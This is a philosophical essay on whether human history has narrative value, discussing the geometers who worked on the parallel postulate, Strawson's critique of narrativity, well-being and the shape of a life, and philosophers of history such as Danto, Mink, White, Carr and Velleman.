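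In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri assumed that Euclid's fifth postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. He proved a series of strange theorems, then rejected the results as repugnant to the nature of a straight line. Thirty years later, a student at Göttingen named Georg Klügel examined about thirty attempted proofs of the postulate, including Saccheri's, and found them all faulty. Johann Lambert read Klügel and took the strange theorems further. Farkas Bolyai, who had studied at Göttingen under Klügel's old supervisor, spent years on the problem and begged his son János to leave it alone. János ignored him, and in 1832 he published a geometry in which the postulate is false. Nikolai Lobachevsky had published one in Kazan shortly before. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, so nobody could have proved the fifth postulate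 from the other four.

Each of these people had a memory and goals, and most used what others had left, but nobody directed the work. In the smallpox case, Zhdanov and Henderson at least shared Jenner's aim. Saccheri, however, wanted the opposite of what Beltrami achieved, so the two can hardly be said to have intended anything together. Yet the failed proofs contributed to the later success, because they gave mathematicians theorems to build on and a reason to suspect that no proof existed.

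In an imagined alternative history, every attempt disappears with the person who made it, and someone in the nineteenth century discovers the new geometry from scratch. People prove the same theorems and are as well off as in the actual history. If the actual history still seems better, the reason may be that the earlier efforts weren't wasted.

Kauppinen's account suggests another explanation, that later success made the earlier mathematicians' own lives go better. But Saccheri wanted to vindicate Euclid, and later work defeated that goal. This case therefore supports the pattern view better than the granary case does, since the survivors there may have wanted exactly what the engineers achieved. Kauppinen's explanation could still be right, though, because Saccheri presumably also wanted people to understand geometry better. Some of the connections between these mathematicians are also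 weaker than a short account suggests. János Bolyai probably never read Saccheri, and the earlier work influenced him largely through his father.

### Stars, ant colonies and evolution

If a pattern of events is enough to give a history narrative value, then things other than human beings have valuable stories. A massive star forms from a cloud of gas, burns for millions of years, runs out of fuel and explodes. The explosion scatters oxygen and iron, which become part of later stars and planets. A single queen founds an ant colony, which may survive floods and raids but usually dies out after she does. An asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out most of the dinosaurs, and mammals spread into the space they left. These histories all have beginnings, crises and endings, and their later events depend on earlier ones.

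The galaxy would then have contained billions of valuable stories before anything in it was alive. We would also have at least a slight reason to prefer a lifeless universe where stars explode and seed new stars to one where they just fade.

Holland and O'Neill accept part of this view. They say that hurricanes have a history of their own, as well as a role in the histories of the people and places they strike. They also argue that we need a history of nature to explain why environmental loss can be tragic. They think a tragedy requires a story, which is why losing a forest can be a tragedy while running out of sugar is only a shortage. A defender of the human story could likewise accept that there are valuable stories everywhere, but then having one would not make humanity very distinctive.

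Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, finds the view "far too permissive" even when applied to land. Supporters of industrial farming could tell a compelling story about human ingenuity and conclude that we should keep growing crops the present way. Scoville suspects that O'Neill, Holland and Light rely on an unstated ecological standard that a story must meet, and would also require it to respect the interests of animals. Human history raises the same problem. In a feud, each generation remembers what the last one suffered and builds on what it did. These connections are at least as close as those between the geometers, but it is hard to believe they make the history better. Moore's principle can allow for this, because he thinks two bad things can form a whole much worse than their sum. But if connections can make a history either better or worse, a defender of the view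 also needs an account of which aims and outcomes are good.

Scoville's reason for treating the natural world differently from the galaxy is that we owe our origin to the natural world and are still part of it. But we also owe the iron in our blood to exploded stars, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Scoville's reason also makes a history's importance depend on its connection with us. That explains why the history of nature matters to human beings better than it explains why human history would be valuable in itself.

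Perhaps stars have meaningful histories without having valuable ones. Scoville discusses a similar argument from Holland's later work. Holland imagines looking into a nest of fledglings that froze or starved because their parent had an accident. He can't see how anyone could find value there, but he thinks the nest still has meaning, because even a bitter meaning can help us understand something. Scoville doubts that there can be meaning where there is no value at all. But if Holland is right that a history can have meaning without value, then showing that human history is meaningful doesn't show that its pattern makes it better.

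### A cast of many

A more promising reply is to restrict what the parts of a valuable story can be. In Moore's example, the beautiful object is part of something very good only when somebody is aware of it. Similarly, a chain of events might have narrative value only if its parts involve loss, effort or understanding, which would exclude the history of stars.

Loss and effort are still broad criteria for narrative value. Animals have been suffering and dying for hundreds of millions of years, so if loss were enough, much of evolutionary history would qualify. If effort were enough, the history of a beaver dam could qualify, since beavers often repair dams that earlier beavers built. Most of the beaver ponds that the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan mapped in Michigan in the 1860s were still recognisable in 2014. But a beaver that mends an old dam presumably doesn't know that it is continuing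 another beaver's work.

Requiring understanding is a stricter condition, and a change to the granary case suggests that there is reason to adopt it beyond excluding stars and beavers. Suppose the badly built granary of the second century collapses and its rubble forms a mound. In the ninth century, builders who have never heard of the famine happen to put a new granary on the mound, where the grain stays dry. The old failure helped cause the new success, and people worked hard on both granaries. Yet this hardly seems to redeem the famine in the way that reading the survivors' record did. The original case was persuasive because someone understood what had gone wrong and used that knowledge.

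Holland and O'Neill may find this condition too strict. They discuss Reposaari, a harbour in Finland where ships used to leave soil carried from southern Europe as ballast and load timber. Seeds in the soil grew, and the area now has a unique flora. Holland and O'Neill think it would be quite wrong to clear out these plants on the grounds that people brought them, since the plants belong to the history of the place. But the sailors had no idea what they were starting. Someone who accepts the condition could answer that a connection nobody understood at the time may affect how we should treat a place now without making its history any better.

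The understanding required can be quite limited. Lambert had to understand Klügel's dissertation, but he didn't need to know how the story would end or see himself as a character in it. This is much less than Velleman or Taylor would ask of a protagonist, and each person needs to meet this condition only for their own link in the chain.

Such a history still needs characters, because at each step someone has to take up what another person left and recognise it as something to build on. The history of non-Euclidean geometry follows Saccheri, then Lambert, then the Bolyais, and it isn't the story of any one of them. So the view has to be modified. A history may have narrative value without a single protagonist, but it needs people who could each be the protagonist of a smaller story. They don't have to form a group agent or think of themselves as a "we".

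The links also determine who belongs to the cast. The geometers' story may include a few hundred people, and a baker on Saccheri's street doesn't join it just by being human. For humanity as a whole to be the cast, the links would have to reach nearly everyone. Almost everyone does speak a language that earlier people shaped and eat crops that earlier people bred, but mostly without thinking about those people. The links that involve the most understanding leave out most of humanity. Saccheri ate bread made from wheat that farmers had improved over thousands of years. Those farmers helped to make his geometry possible, but if the story requires understanding at every link, that contribution doesn't make them part of it.

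## The view that narrative form adds no value, even to one person's life

The case for a valuable human story relies heavily on a comparison with single lives. If a mended marriage makes a life better than a wasted marriage does, then perhaps a federation built from old truces makes a history better too. The National Humanities Center essay assumes that talk of narrative identifies something distinctive about a person's good. Some critics think it only describes goods that we could name in plainer words. If they are right, the comparison does not support the idea of a valuable human story.

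### Living without a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Strawson distinguishes and rejects two claims that people often hold together. The psychological Narrativity thesis is that human beings typically experience their lives as a story, or at least as a collection of stories. The ethical Narrativity thesis is that a richly narrative outlook is essential to living well or to being fully a person. One can accept either claim without the other. Sartre, for example, thought that people constantly turn their lives into stories and that this is a defect.

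Strawson's argument depends on a difference between the human being and the self. Henry James wrote that one of his early books seemed to be the work of quite another person. James knew that he had written it, but he didn't feel that he was the same self who wrote it. Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally feel that the self they are now was around long ago and will still be around years from now, and Episodic if they have little or no such feeling.

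Strawson is Episodic and uses himself as an example. He remembers falling out of a boat, including the sight of the water rushing up, but he has no sense that this happened to the self who now remembers it. He also has no sense of his life as a narrative. A bad memory doesn't explain this temperament, since John Updike had a powerful memory and still wrote of a persistent sensation that he was just beginning. Strawson suspects that genes determine the basics of the temperament and that every culture contains people of both kinds. He classes Plato and Dostoevsky as Diachronic, and Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic.

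If Episodic people are normal, the psychological thesis is false. The ethical thesis could still be true if their lives lacked something important, such as loyalty. Strawson responds with the example of Montaigne, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory but thought he was better at friendship than at anything else. His friendship with Étienne de La Boétie is famous. Musicians improve through practice sessions they needn't remember, and Strawson thinks people can develop morally in the same way. He also suspects that self-narration usually does more harm than good. Each conscious recall alters a memory, so people who keep retelling their lives may drift further from the truth.

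A defender could rescue the psychological thesis by counting any connected series of actions as a narrative, but Strawson replies that this makes the thesis trivial. Making coffee would qualify, because it involves thinking ahead and doing things in the right order. Even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. He therefore takes the serious claim to be that people must *live* their lives as narratives.

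Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, distinguishes the stories people tell themselves from how the events of their lives actually connect, and takes Strawson to be criticising theories about the stories. Kauppinen's theory is about the connections, so Strawson's argument doesn't count against it.

A more direct challenge comes from Strawson's remark that he cares about how he is now, and that the past matters only through its effects on the present. Someone with this attitude wouldn't mind whether ten hard years had been redeemed or wasted, so long as the present was the same. If the attitude is reasonable, the preference for redemption may be a matter of temperament. Defenders of narrative value would have to say that redemption can be good for people who don't care about it, or that it is good only for those who do.

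### How defenders of narrative reply

Battersby (2006), in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation*, called Strawson's essay a groundbreaking attack on a view that had become almost standard. Later writers have conceded much to it. Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, easily identifies with the Episodic type and agrees that many claims about the narrative self are overstated.

Strawson points out that he isn't really a person on the strong form of Marya Schechtman's early theory. She replied in a 2007 essay that weakened the theory's narrative requirement. People must recognise that they continue over time and that their past actions affect their present rights and responsibilities, but they needn't think of their lives as resembling novels. An Episodic who repays an old loan because he borrowed the money would seem to meet this requirement. In the interview *Moral Selves,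 Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she says that people need narrative competencies to be moral selves, but not to be persons in the most basic sense. Strawson would probably still disagree, since he thinks a proper sense of responsibility requires neither a Diachronic nor a narrative outlook.

These replies are about what it takes to be a person or a moral self. A person could meet all of Schechtman's conditions and still be no better off for having a well-shaped life. So even if Schechtman is right and Strawson is wrong, that doesn't show that narrative form adds value to a life.

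### Lives are not novels

Peter Lamarque, a philosopher of literature, warns against treating real lives as literary works. Events in a novel have a function. The convict appears on the marshes at the start of *Great Expectations* because Dickens needs him later as Pip's secret benefactor. Real events have causes, but usually no such function. In Sarajevo in June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver turned into the wrong street and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. A novelist would have included the wrong turn to start the war, but the driver took it because nobody had told him that the route had changed.

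Believers in narrative value can accept this, because they needn't claim that early events happen for the sake of later ones. The famine in the granary case had no purpose, but people still learned from it. Lamarque's warning is still useful when thinking about humanity, because people may be tempted to say that past generations suffered *so that* later ones could flourish.

Berg argues that good lives often make bad stories. Someone may take up pottery, drop it, return to it years later and never become very good, yet get a great deal out of it. Kauppinen thinks that someone who has studied philosophy for twelve years may reasonably prefer a job as a philosopher to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, because the twelve years would otherwise go to waste. But Berg thinks it is often fine to quit, even when the pursuit is still enjoyable. In another example, Michael, a new science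 teacher, is choosing how to spend his free time. Tutoring fits his job better than working at a soup kitchen, a book on bioethics better than a graphic novel, and a chemistry club better than kickball. Each choice makes sense, but someone who always chose the better fit would have a rather narrow life.

A civilisation could make Michael's mistake too. A city famous for its bridges might keep paying for engineers and never for musicians, because engineering continues what earlier citizens began. Berg also doubts that narrative theories give correct assessments of lives with no central project. Human history has no central project either, so a theory that works for the politician's long campaign may be of little use in assessing it.

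### Welfare that the numbers leave out

People who accept these points may still feel that a rising history is better than a falling one. Feldman (2004) defends hedonism, roughly the view that the good life is the pleasant life, so he has to explain the similar feeling about single lives in another way. According to Kauppinen, Feldman suggests two explanations. People who imagine an improving life may unconsciously add the pleasure of watching it improve, although the example doesn't allow this. Or they may be responding to a kind of beauty in the life, which doesn't make it better for the person living it. Velleman anticipated the first kind of charge in *Well-Being and Time*, where he imagines a critic who says that people silently refuse to accept that the two lives have equal sums.

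The same thing could easily happen with the two histories that total 55. We picture parents in the rising history who expect their children to live better than they did, and people in the falling one who walk past aqueducts that nobody can repair. The welfare figures already include this hope and regret, but that is hard to remember. Suppose a reader unconsciously adds 0.5 to each of the nine centuries that improve on the one before, and subtracts 0.5 from each of the nine that are worse. The totals become 59.5 and 50.5, and the reader prefers the rising history even though its shape has added no value.

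Masny's mayfly case seems to support Feldman, since the preference for improvement disappeared there. But each generation of mayflies vanishes before the next hatches, so it has neither hope for its descendants nor any connection with them, and we can't tell from this case which of these mattered. The granary case is a better test. Suppose the people who eat well in the ninth century don't know why their grain is safe, and the engineers enjoy their work equally in both versions. Then hidden pleasure gives us no reason to prefer the history in which the engineers read the survivors' record.

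A narrative's beauty might still add value. A defender who claims only that the human story has impersonal value could welcome this, since a thing can be beautiful without benefiting anyone. Kauppinen mentions that John Martin Fischer, who writes on narrative and free will, seems content to treat narrative value as a kind of aesthetic value. But if narrative value is aesthetic, it is hard to explain why the century of sieges isn't more valuable than the century of drains.

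### Should anyone pay to redeem the past?

Ben Bradley has a different objection, about choices. In Kauppinen's version of the case, Don has been married to Betty for twenty years, and after many struggles they are fairly happy. From now on, he would be somewhat better off with Megan. But if he stays with Betty, their early struggles will have led to something, so his life as a whole may be better. Bradley sees nothing imprudent in choosing the best available future. If the value of a whole life and the value of its future both count, it seems prudent for Don both to stay and to leave.

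Kauppinen responds with an invented Martin Luther Bling, whose life is the same as Martin Luther King's until 1966. Bling then sells his name to advertisers and opens a civil rights theme park with segregated facilities. His last three years are somewhat better than King's, but he has undone much of what he worked for. Kauppinen thinks it would have been good advice to tell Bling, for his own sake, not to do this. As for the conflict, Kauppinen suggests that people may partly decide for themselves how much weight to give their whole lives, but that the more closely they are psychologically connected with their past selves, the more the past must count.

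This answer creates a problem for the human story. Suppose three generations have cut terraces into a mountainside, and their descendants can either finish the work or move to the coast and live slightly better. Finishing would keep the earlier labour from being in vain, but the living would be slightly worse off, and most of those who did the labour are dead. If we extend Kauppinen's rule from one person to humanity, the past should get little weight, because people have few psychological connections with strangers who died centuries ago. The human story could then have some value but give living people hardly any reason to make sacrifices for it.

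### The shape of a life as a sign

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, offers an explanation more favorable to narrative. Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson, the American football star who lost his reputation after his murder trial and later went to prison, with the invented J. O. Nospmis, whose life goes from bad to good. Nospmis grows up around gangs, goes to prison for armed robbery and becomes a much-loved basketball coach. Even if we suppose Simpson has let the past go and doesn't suffer from the contrast, Dorsey thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks.

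Dorsey argues that an upward slope in well-being doesn't itself make a life better. Imagine two people who spend their entire lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine slightly raises the level of pleasure twice a year and the other slightly lowers it, but the total is the same in both lives. Dorsey finds it implausible that the order could matter. Order doesn't seem to matter over short periods either. A weekend that starts with a party and ends with a hangover is no worse than one with the two in reverse order.

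Dorsey concludes that a rising life is valuable as a sign. It usually indicates that events belong together in successful long-term projects, but it can be misleading. The baseball manager Jack McKeon had his greatest success in his seventies, while the football player John Riggins had his at thirty-three. Both achieved what they set out to do, and a football career can be expected to peak early, so Riggins's life isn't worse for its early peak.

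By the same reasoning, a civilisation that did its best mathematics and built its finest harbours in three early centuries, then lived quietly in modest comfort, needn't have a worse history than one that developed late. If every generation lived attached to pleasure machines, it would hardly matter whether the dial went from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 1. In ordinary history, a rise often does indicate that people succeeded at something, such as draining a marsh or founding a school that lasted. But these projects belong to particular people and groups, so on this explanation a rising history may be better simply because more people achieved what they were trying to do.

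Dorsey also questions whether success has to be an extra value on top of the total. Like Kauppinen and unlike Velleman, Dorsey thinks the links between events can affect how well off someone is at the time. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the prize for the best college football player, is better for someone who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the theatre and wins it by accident. If that is right, the granary engineers' success may already be worth more to them because it completes a long effort. A full count of each century's welfare would include this, so two histories that both came to 55 on that count could be equally good. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) similarly argues that the shape of a single life gives us no reason to believe in a value that isn't good for us at any particular time.

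Dorsey accepts that narrative has value, however, and is tempted to say that narrative structure is the most significant element in how good a life is. Dorsey disagrees with Velleman about where to count that value, but thinks both ways of counting can rank lives in the same order.

### The James Dean effect

People's judgments about whole lives may also be unreliable. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi report three studies of how a life's ending affects ratings of that life. Daniel Kahneman describes the design in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Participants read about an invented woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash at 30 or at 60. In other versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy. Participants rated how desirable her life was as a whole and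 how much total happiness it contained.

Participants rated the life that ended abruptly as better than the one with the extra pleasant years. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Conversely, participants rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years than if it ended without them. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

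This is odd because the extra years add happiness. If an extremely happy year is worth, say, 10 and a merely pleasant one 6, adding five pleasant years to thirty extremely happy ones raises the total from 300 to 330. It also lowers the average from 10 to about 9.4, so participants may have been judging by the average. But that can't be the whole explanation, because less intense years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at the end, and moving them doesn't change the average. The participants seem to have given the ending extra weight.

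Rating Jen's life as less desirable with the extra pleasant years isn't necessarily a mistake, since Velleman and others deny that the best life is the one with the largest sum of happiness. The ratings of total happiness are harder to defend, because adding pleasant years can't reduce a total, whatever makes a life good. Kahneman reports that the extra years lowered these ratings too, and that doubling the length of Jen's life had no effect on either rating.

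The studies varied the length and ending of lives but did not compare rising and falling lives with equal sums, so they are only indirect evidence about shape. Still, the rising history ends at 10 and the falling one at 1, so anyone who gives the ending extra weight will prefer the rising history. Giving endings extra weight can't explain the preferences in Velleman's marriages or the granary case, because both versions of each end equally well. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt the preference for upward trends than the preference for redemption.

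The James Dean effect is also a reason for caution in judging how human history should end. Suppose humanity has ten centuries at a welfare level of 10 and then dies out suddenly and painlessly, for a total of 100. In a second history, those ten centuries are followed by three more at a level of 6, for a total of 118. Someone subject to the effect may find the first history more attractive, although the second adds three centuries of people with good lives.

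### From one life to ten centuries

Strawson's objection is hard to apply to humanity, which contains people of both temperaments and has no obvious temperament of its own. Episodic people can know a great deal about their past but lack the sense that they were there, and a civilisation's archives don't supply that sense. Most people know something about ancient Egypt, but hardly anyone feels that "we" built the pyramids. In that respect humanity today looks rather Episodic, and Strawson wouldn't think this a defect. Farmers can benefit from centuries of plant breeding without knowing who did it, much as musicians benefit from practice they have forgotten.

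Archives help with Strawson's worry about distortion. Recalling a memory may alter it, but reading a tax register doesn't change it, so later readers can check a popular story against the register if they choose to.

Feldman's and Dorsey's explanations don't depend on temperament, so they extend more easily to humanity. To see what they leave unexplained, suppose the famine's survivors wrote their record only to settle who was to blame. In one history, engineers learn from the record how to build a safe granary. In another, the record has burned, and the engineers learn the same thing from their own tests, with the same effort. The two histories have equal welfare in every century and the same ending, and nobody's project succeeds in one but fails in the other.

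Anyone who still prefers the first history must think the connection is valuable in itself. The preference is probably much weaker here than in the original case, which suggests that it depended partly on what the survivors hoped to achieve. A believer in narrative value can say that the famine in the first history at least did some good. A critic can reply that the good it did was to give the engineers knowledge, which the engineers in the second history also have.

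## Whether the plot is in the events or in the telling

Both sides of the disagreement about the burned record assume that events can be connected whether or not anyone describes them. Philosophers of history have asked how much of a story exists before anyone tells it. If none of it does, then historians make "the human story" out of the past, and anyone who says that one history has a better plot than another is praising only the historians' work.

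### What an eyewitness can't write

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows about everything as it happens, even in people's minds, and immediately writes it all down. *What did Danto show?* explains why even this record would be deficient as history. In May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors out of a window in Prague. The Chronicler could describe the fall perfectly but couldn't write that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody knew yet that the fighting would last thirty years.

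Danto called "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a narrative sentence. By his definition, quoted in *Danto's Dialectic*, such sentences refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earliest. Another example is "The famine's survivors wrote the record that taught later engineers to build safely." No survivor could have known this. But a historian who writes it in the tenth century is using hindsight to find a connection, not inventing one, because the survivors did write the record and the engineers did learn from it.

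Danto's point limits what anyone can say about humanity as a whole. As long as history continues, events from 1800 can acquire new true descriptions, and some of these may matter more than any we have now. Danto criticised philosophers who claim to know the meaning of all history, because they describe the present in the light of a future that hasn't happened.

Louis Mink, another American philosopher, went further. From around 1970, he influentially defended the view that historical narratives are imaginative constructions and not representations of the past, as James (2010) explains in *Louis Mink, “Postmodernism”, and the Vocation of Historiography*. In his best-known phrase, stories "are not lived but told". Life has no beginnings, middles or ends, so a historian has to supply them. Suppose that in the tenth century rats get into the new granaries and spread a plague. A historian who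 stops in the ninth century tells a story of redemption, while one who continues into the tenth tells a story about the dangers of storing so much grain in one place. Both can report the same link between the record and the engineers.

Mink also noticed that stories can't simply be joined together as facts can. If we join a list of facts about Lancashire to one about Bengal, we get a longer list. But a story about the rise of Lancashire's cotton mills and one about the ruin of Bengal's weavers don't make one story until somebody finds a plot that includes both. Mink thought that people who picture the past as a single untold story for historians to find still hold an assumption from the universal histories they claim to have given up.

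### Industrialisation as progress and as tragedy

The American historian Hayden White studied the plots that historians supply when they arrange events into a story, which is called emplotment. *Stories About History* (2002) lists the four kinds of plot that White described in his 1973 book *Metahistory*. In a romance, the hero triumphs over the world. A comedy ends with opposing forces reconciled. A tragedy reminds humanity of its own limitations and those of the world, according to The York Historian's *Hayden White* (2017). In a satire, people never master their circumstances. A single history can combine several of these kinds, as in a satirical comedy.

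The last two centuries show how much room this leaves. Here are some facts about them:

- In 1800 there were about a billion people, and roughly four in ten children died before the age of five. Today there are more than eight billion people, and fewer than one child in twenty dies that young.
- Steam-powered mills in Lancashire spun cotton that enslaved people had picked in the American South, and many of the mill workers were children.
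- Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s and the United States abolished it in 1865. Factory laws gradually took children out of the British mills.
- In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Germany used the process to make explosives in the First World War. Today it provides fertiliser for crops that feed nearly half the world.
- The burning of coal, oil and gas has raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from about 280 parts per million to more than 420, and has warmed the planet by more than one degree Celsius.

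Someone could tell this as a story of progress. For thousands of years, parents expected to bury some of their children. Then people learned to use coal instead of muscle power, and grew rich enough to pay for drains, doctors and schools. The early mills depended on slavery and child labour, but reformers fought both and won. People used Haber's process to make explosives for a war before it fed billions. Warming is the latest in a series of harms that industry has caused, and people understand it much better than anyone in 1800 understood cholera.

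The same facts can also be told as a tragedy. People wanted to escape cold, hunger and exhausting work, and coal gave them the means. They wanted it so much that they accepted slavery and put children to work in the mills. Reformers ended those cruelties, but people kept burning coal. The new fertiliser allowed the population to grow by billions, who all needed energy. So the success that saved the children also warmed the climate, which now threatens the harvests their descendants depend on.

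Neither telling contains a false sentence, but they differ in which events they treat as the turning point and the ending. Abolition is a climax in the first and almost a side plot in the second. More facts wouldn't necessarily show which telling is right, because a new solar farm can be the next success in one and a remedy that comes too late in the other. This is awkward for the view that a history is better for being a story of progress and worse for being a tragedy. The same history would then be better or worse than its welfare alone would make it, depending on who told it.

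### Plans that already have a plot

David Carr rejects the starting point that Mink and White share, that life is a structureless sequence until someone narrates it. In *Narrative and the Real World*, an essay first published in the 1980s, he argues that narrative structure "inheres in the events themselves", because people who act look at the present as they expect to see it later, when the action is complete. On his account, a historian's retrospective view extends and refines the view those people already had.

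A mill owner who buys a steam engine in 1820 already imagines the year when it will have paid for itself, which guides what he notices. He follows the price of coal and ignores what his foreman wears. If the boiler bursts, he can see for himself that his plan has failed. He has been living through something with a beginning, a middle and an intended end, and he selected what was relevant before anyone wrote about it.

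This is a good reply to Mink for one person's plans. Carr extends it to communities that tell a story about a "we", but industrialisation was not the plan of any such community. The mill owner wanted cheaper yarn, Haber wanted ammonia, and a mother who boiled her baby's water wanted the baby to live. None of them was trying to bring about the industrial world. Much of what links their actions is unintended, and an unintended result can't be the ending that someone had in mind.

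One of the first scientists to predict the warming at the centre of the tragic telling thought it might benefit people. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would heat the planet, and he later wrote that people might enjoy a better climate as a result.

Carr's argument therefore supports a patchy human story. Some stretches of history, such as the campaign against smallpox, have a plot that people were already following at the time. But for the reason Mink gave, millions of small plots don't add up to the large one that "the human story" is supposed to refer to.

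### An audience for humanity

David Velleman, whose earlier essay did much to make narrative value respectable, gives a different account of what storytellers supply. In *Narrative Explanation* (2003), he asks what makes a series of events into a story. The novelist E. M. Forster thought it was causation. On his view, "The king died and then the queen died" has no plot, but adding that she died of grief gives it one. The philosopher Noël Carroll similarly requires earlier events to be causally necessary, in the circumstances, for later ones. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and many centuries later Copernicus did too, but Carroll denies that this is a narrative unless Aristarchus influenced Copernicus.

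Velleman agrees that there could be no plots without causes but doubts that causes are what make a plot. His counterexample, from Aristotle, is a man who murders Mitys and is later killed when a statue of Mitys falls on him. Even if the statue fell by accident, this is plainly a story. Velleman thinks this is because it takes the audience through a complete emotional sequence, in which the murder arouses indignation and the statue's fall satisfies it.

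Events alone can't give a story a beginning or an end, because every event has earlier causes and later effects. Velleman writes that there are "no beginnings or endings in the flow of events". Emotions do have them. Fear can start a story because it can arise out of nowhere, but it can't finish one because it makes people act in ways that tend to end it. Grief can't start a story because it depends on an earlier attachment to whatever has been lost, but it can finish one because it doesn't drive people to change anything. Velleman compares the sequence to the ticking of a clock, in which we hear "tick" as a beginning and "tock" as an end although the sounds may be the same. By the end of a story, the audience has reached a stable feeling about the whole series of events.

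This feeling is a kind of understanding, but readers who know how to feel about a war may easily think they also know why it happened. Velleman finds some truth here in White's view that historians impose stories on the past, though he agrees with Carroll that a history isn't false just because it selects its events. The progress and tragedy tellings both invite the mistake Velleman describes. A reader who finishes the first with relief, or the second with sorrow, may feel that it has explained industrialisation, though neither does much to explain why coal-fired industry took off in Britain and not in China.

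If a story needs an audience's emotions, the obvious audience for a single life is the person living it. The woman who mends her marriage can feel the relief herself. Unless humanity is a subject with feelings of its own, someone else has to be its audience. People alive today are the natural choice, but they bring different attachments to the same history. A reader who cares about the weavers of Bengal can grieve at their ruin, while one who has never thought about them sees it as just a detail in how cloth became cheap.

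Today's readers are also still in the middle of the story. Most of what they feel about humanity's future is hope or fear, and Velleman counts both as unstable emotions, which later events turn into other emotions. Aliens who arrived after humanity's end might reach a settled feeling about the whole of human history, but if they felt neither fear nor grief, they might find no story in it.

Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, suggests a way to depend less on who is listening. He points out that Velleman moves from describing how an audience feels to saying how it should feel. Someone who learns that a friend is in pain and feels nothing has failed to respond fittingly. Narratives, on this view, help people respond fittingly to the social world. If so, the deaths of mill children call for sorrow whether or not any reader feels it, and humanity's narrative may not need an actual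 audience.

But fitting responses don't determine a single plot. Relief that so many children now survive is fitting, and so is dread about the climate. Prescott-Couch also describes how much a reader's position can differ from a character's. In a study of poor fathers in American cities, the men are overjoyed to learn that their girlfriends are pregnant, while the reader, who knows that many of the men will leave, is sad. Both responses may be fitting for the people who have them. If the reader's sadness helps make the book a tragedy, part of the tragedy comes from a point of view that nobody in the events had.

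### Who burned the coal?

Casting "people" as the hero of both tellings of industrialisation was also a choice. In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) object to a popular story about the Anthropocene, some scientists' name for an age in which human activity dominates the Earth. In that story, the human species learns to control fire, rises to power and eventually burns fossil fuels. Malm and Hornborg argue that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. Like the critics Chakrabarty answers, they think the species story ignores inequalities among human beings, and they add that it hinders action on the crisis.

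The history largely supports them. In the early nineteenth century Britain burned most of the world's coal, and British mill owners, not their workers, decided to install steam engines. *Delusions about the Human in the Anthropocene* makes the related complaint that the scientists chose James Watt's steam engine as their starting point, which points to Europe's industrialisation, yet blamed humanity as a whole.

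Control of fire was no doubt necessary for steam engines, but people controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years without building any, so citing it does little to explain why they were built. It also treats particular people's decisions as if they simply followed from the nature of the species. This is similar to the mistake Lamarque warned against, of treating real events as if they had a function in a plot.

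Strictly, Malm and Hornborg's objection concerns who caused the events, not who the protagonist is. A family in Bangladesh can lose its home to a flood without having caused global warming, so humanity might still be the protagonist of a history that only some of its members caused. But the storyteller would still have to say how humanity fared. In the 1830s mill owners did well and cotton pickers did terribly, so an average of their fortunes would describe neither group.

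The same standard has to apply to achievements. If relatively few people made the decisions that warmed the planet, and humanity therefore didn't warm it, then humanity didn't discover how to make fertiliser from air. A storyteller who credits all of us with vaccines but blames a few capitalists for coal is choosing the protagonist to suit the moral, and so is one who does the opposite.

One remedy is to follow several groups at once. Prescott-Couch discusses *Evicted*, the sociologist Matthew Desmond's book about housing in Milwaukee, which interweaves the stories of landlords and tenants so that neither side's actions seem to explain everything. A history of cotton could similarly move between the picker, the spinner, the owner and the weaver in Bengal. It would be fairer than a story about "mankind", but it would be about humanity only as a topic.

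### Does it matter if the plot is made up?

Even if Mink is right that historians supply the plot, the plot could still have value. Nothing in the seven stars of the Plough makes them a plough, but sailors have used the pattern to find north, which made it valuable to them even though it did nothing for the stars.

De Bres (2018), in *Narrative and Meaning in Life*, defends a view of individual lives that gives storytelling this sort of role. De Bres distinguishes relationists, who think that a life gains meaning from how its events are related, from recountists, who think that it gains meaning when somebody tells a story about those relations. Velleman's 1991 essay and Kauppinen's work are relationist, while de Bres is a recountist. Dean (2023), in *Meaning and Social Phenomena*, sets out the details. The story must be true and follow certain conventions of storytelling. It selects some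 events, joins them into a whole, and shares general features with other people's stories. This makes the life more intelligible, which brings the further goods of understanding one's life better and seeing what one has in common with others.

In a 2025 interview on Philosophy Talk's *Narrative and the Meaning of Life*, de Bres says that the arc of a life comes from the telling but also depends on what happened. A false story may make someone feel that their life is meaningful without making it so. There can also be many true stories about one life, and other people can tell them for someone who can't. De Bres doesn't extend this to humanity, but if we do, the two tellings of industrialisation don't have to compete, because each may help its readers understand something, and historians can tell the story that humanity can't tell for itself.

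However, the extension changes what is valuable. De Bres regards the value of narrative meaning as purely instrumental, so the final value lies in the understanding and sense of community that readers gain. Suppose a truthful and widely read world history appears now. People may understand one another better, which is a gain, but the nineteenth century is no better than it was. A falling history could also produce as much understanding as a rising one if it had good historians. So this view can't support the preference for the rising history, or for the history in which engineers learn from the famine.

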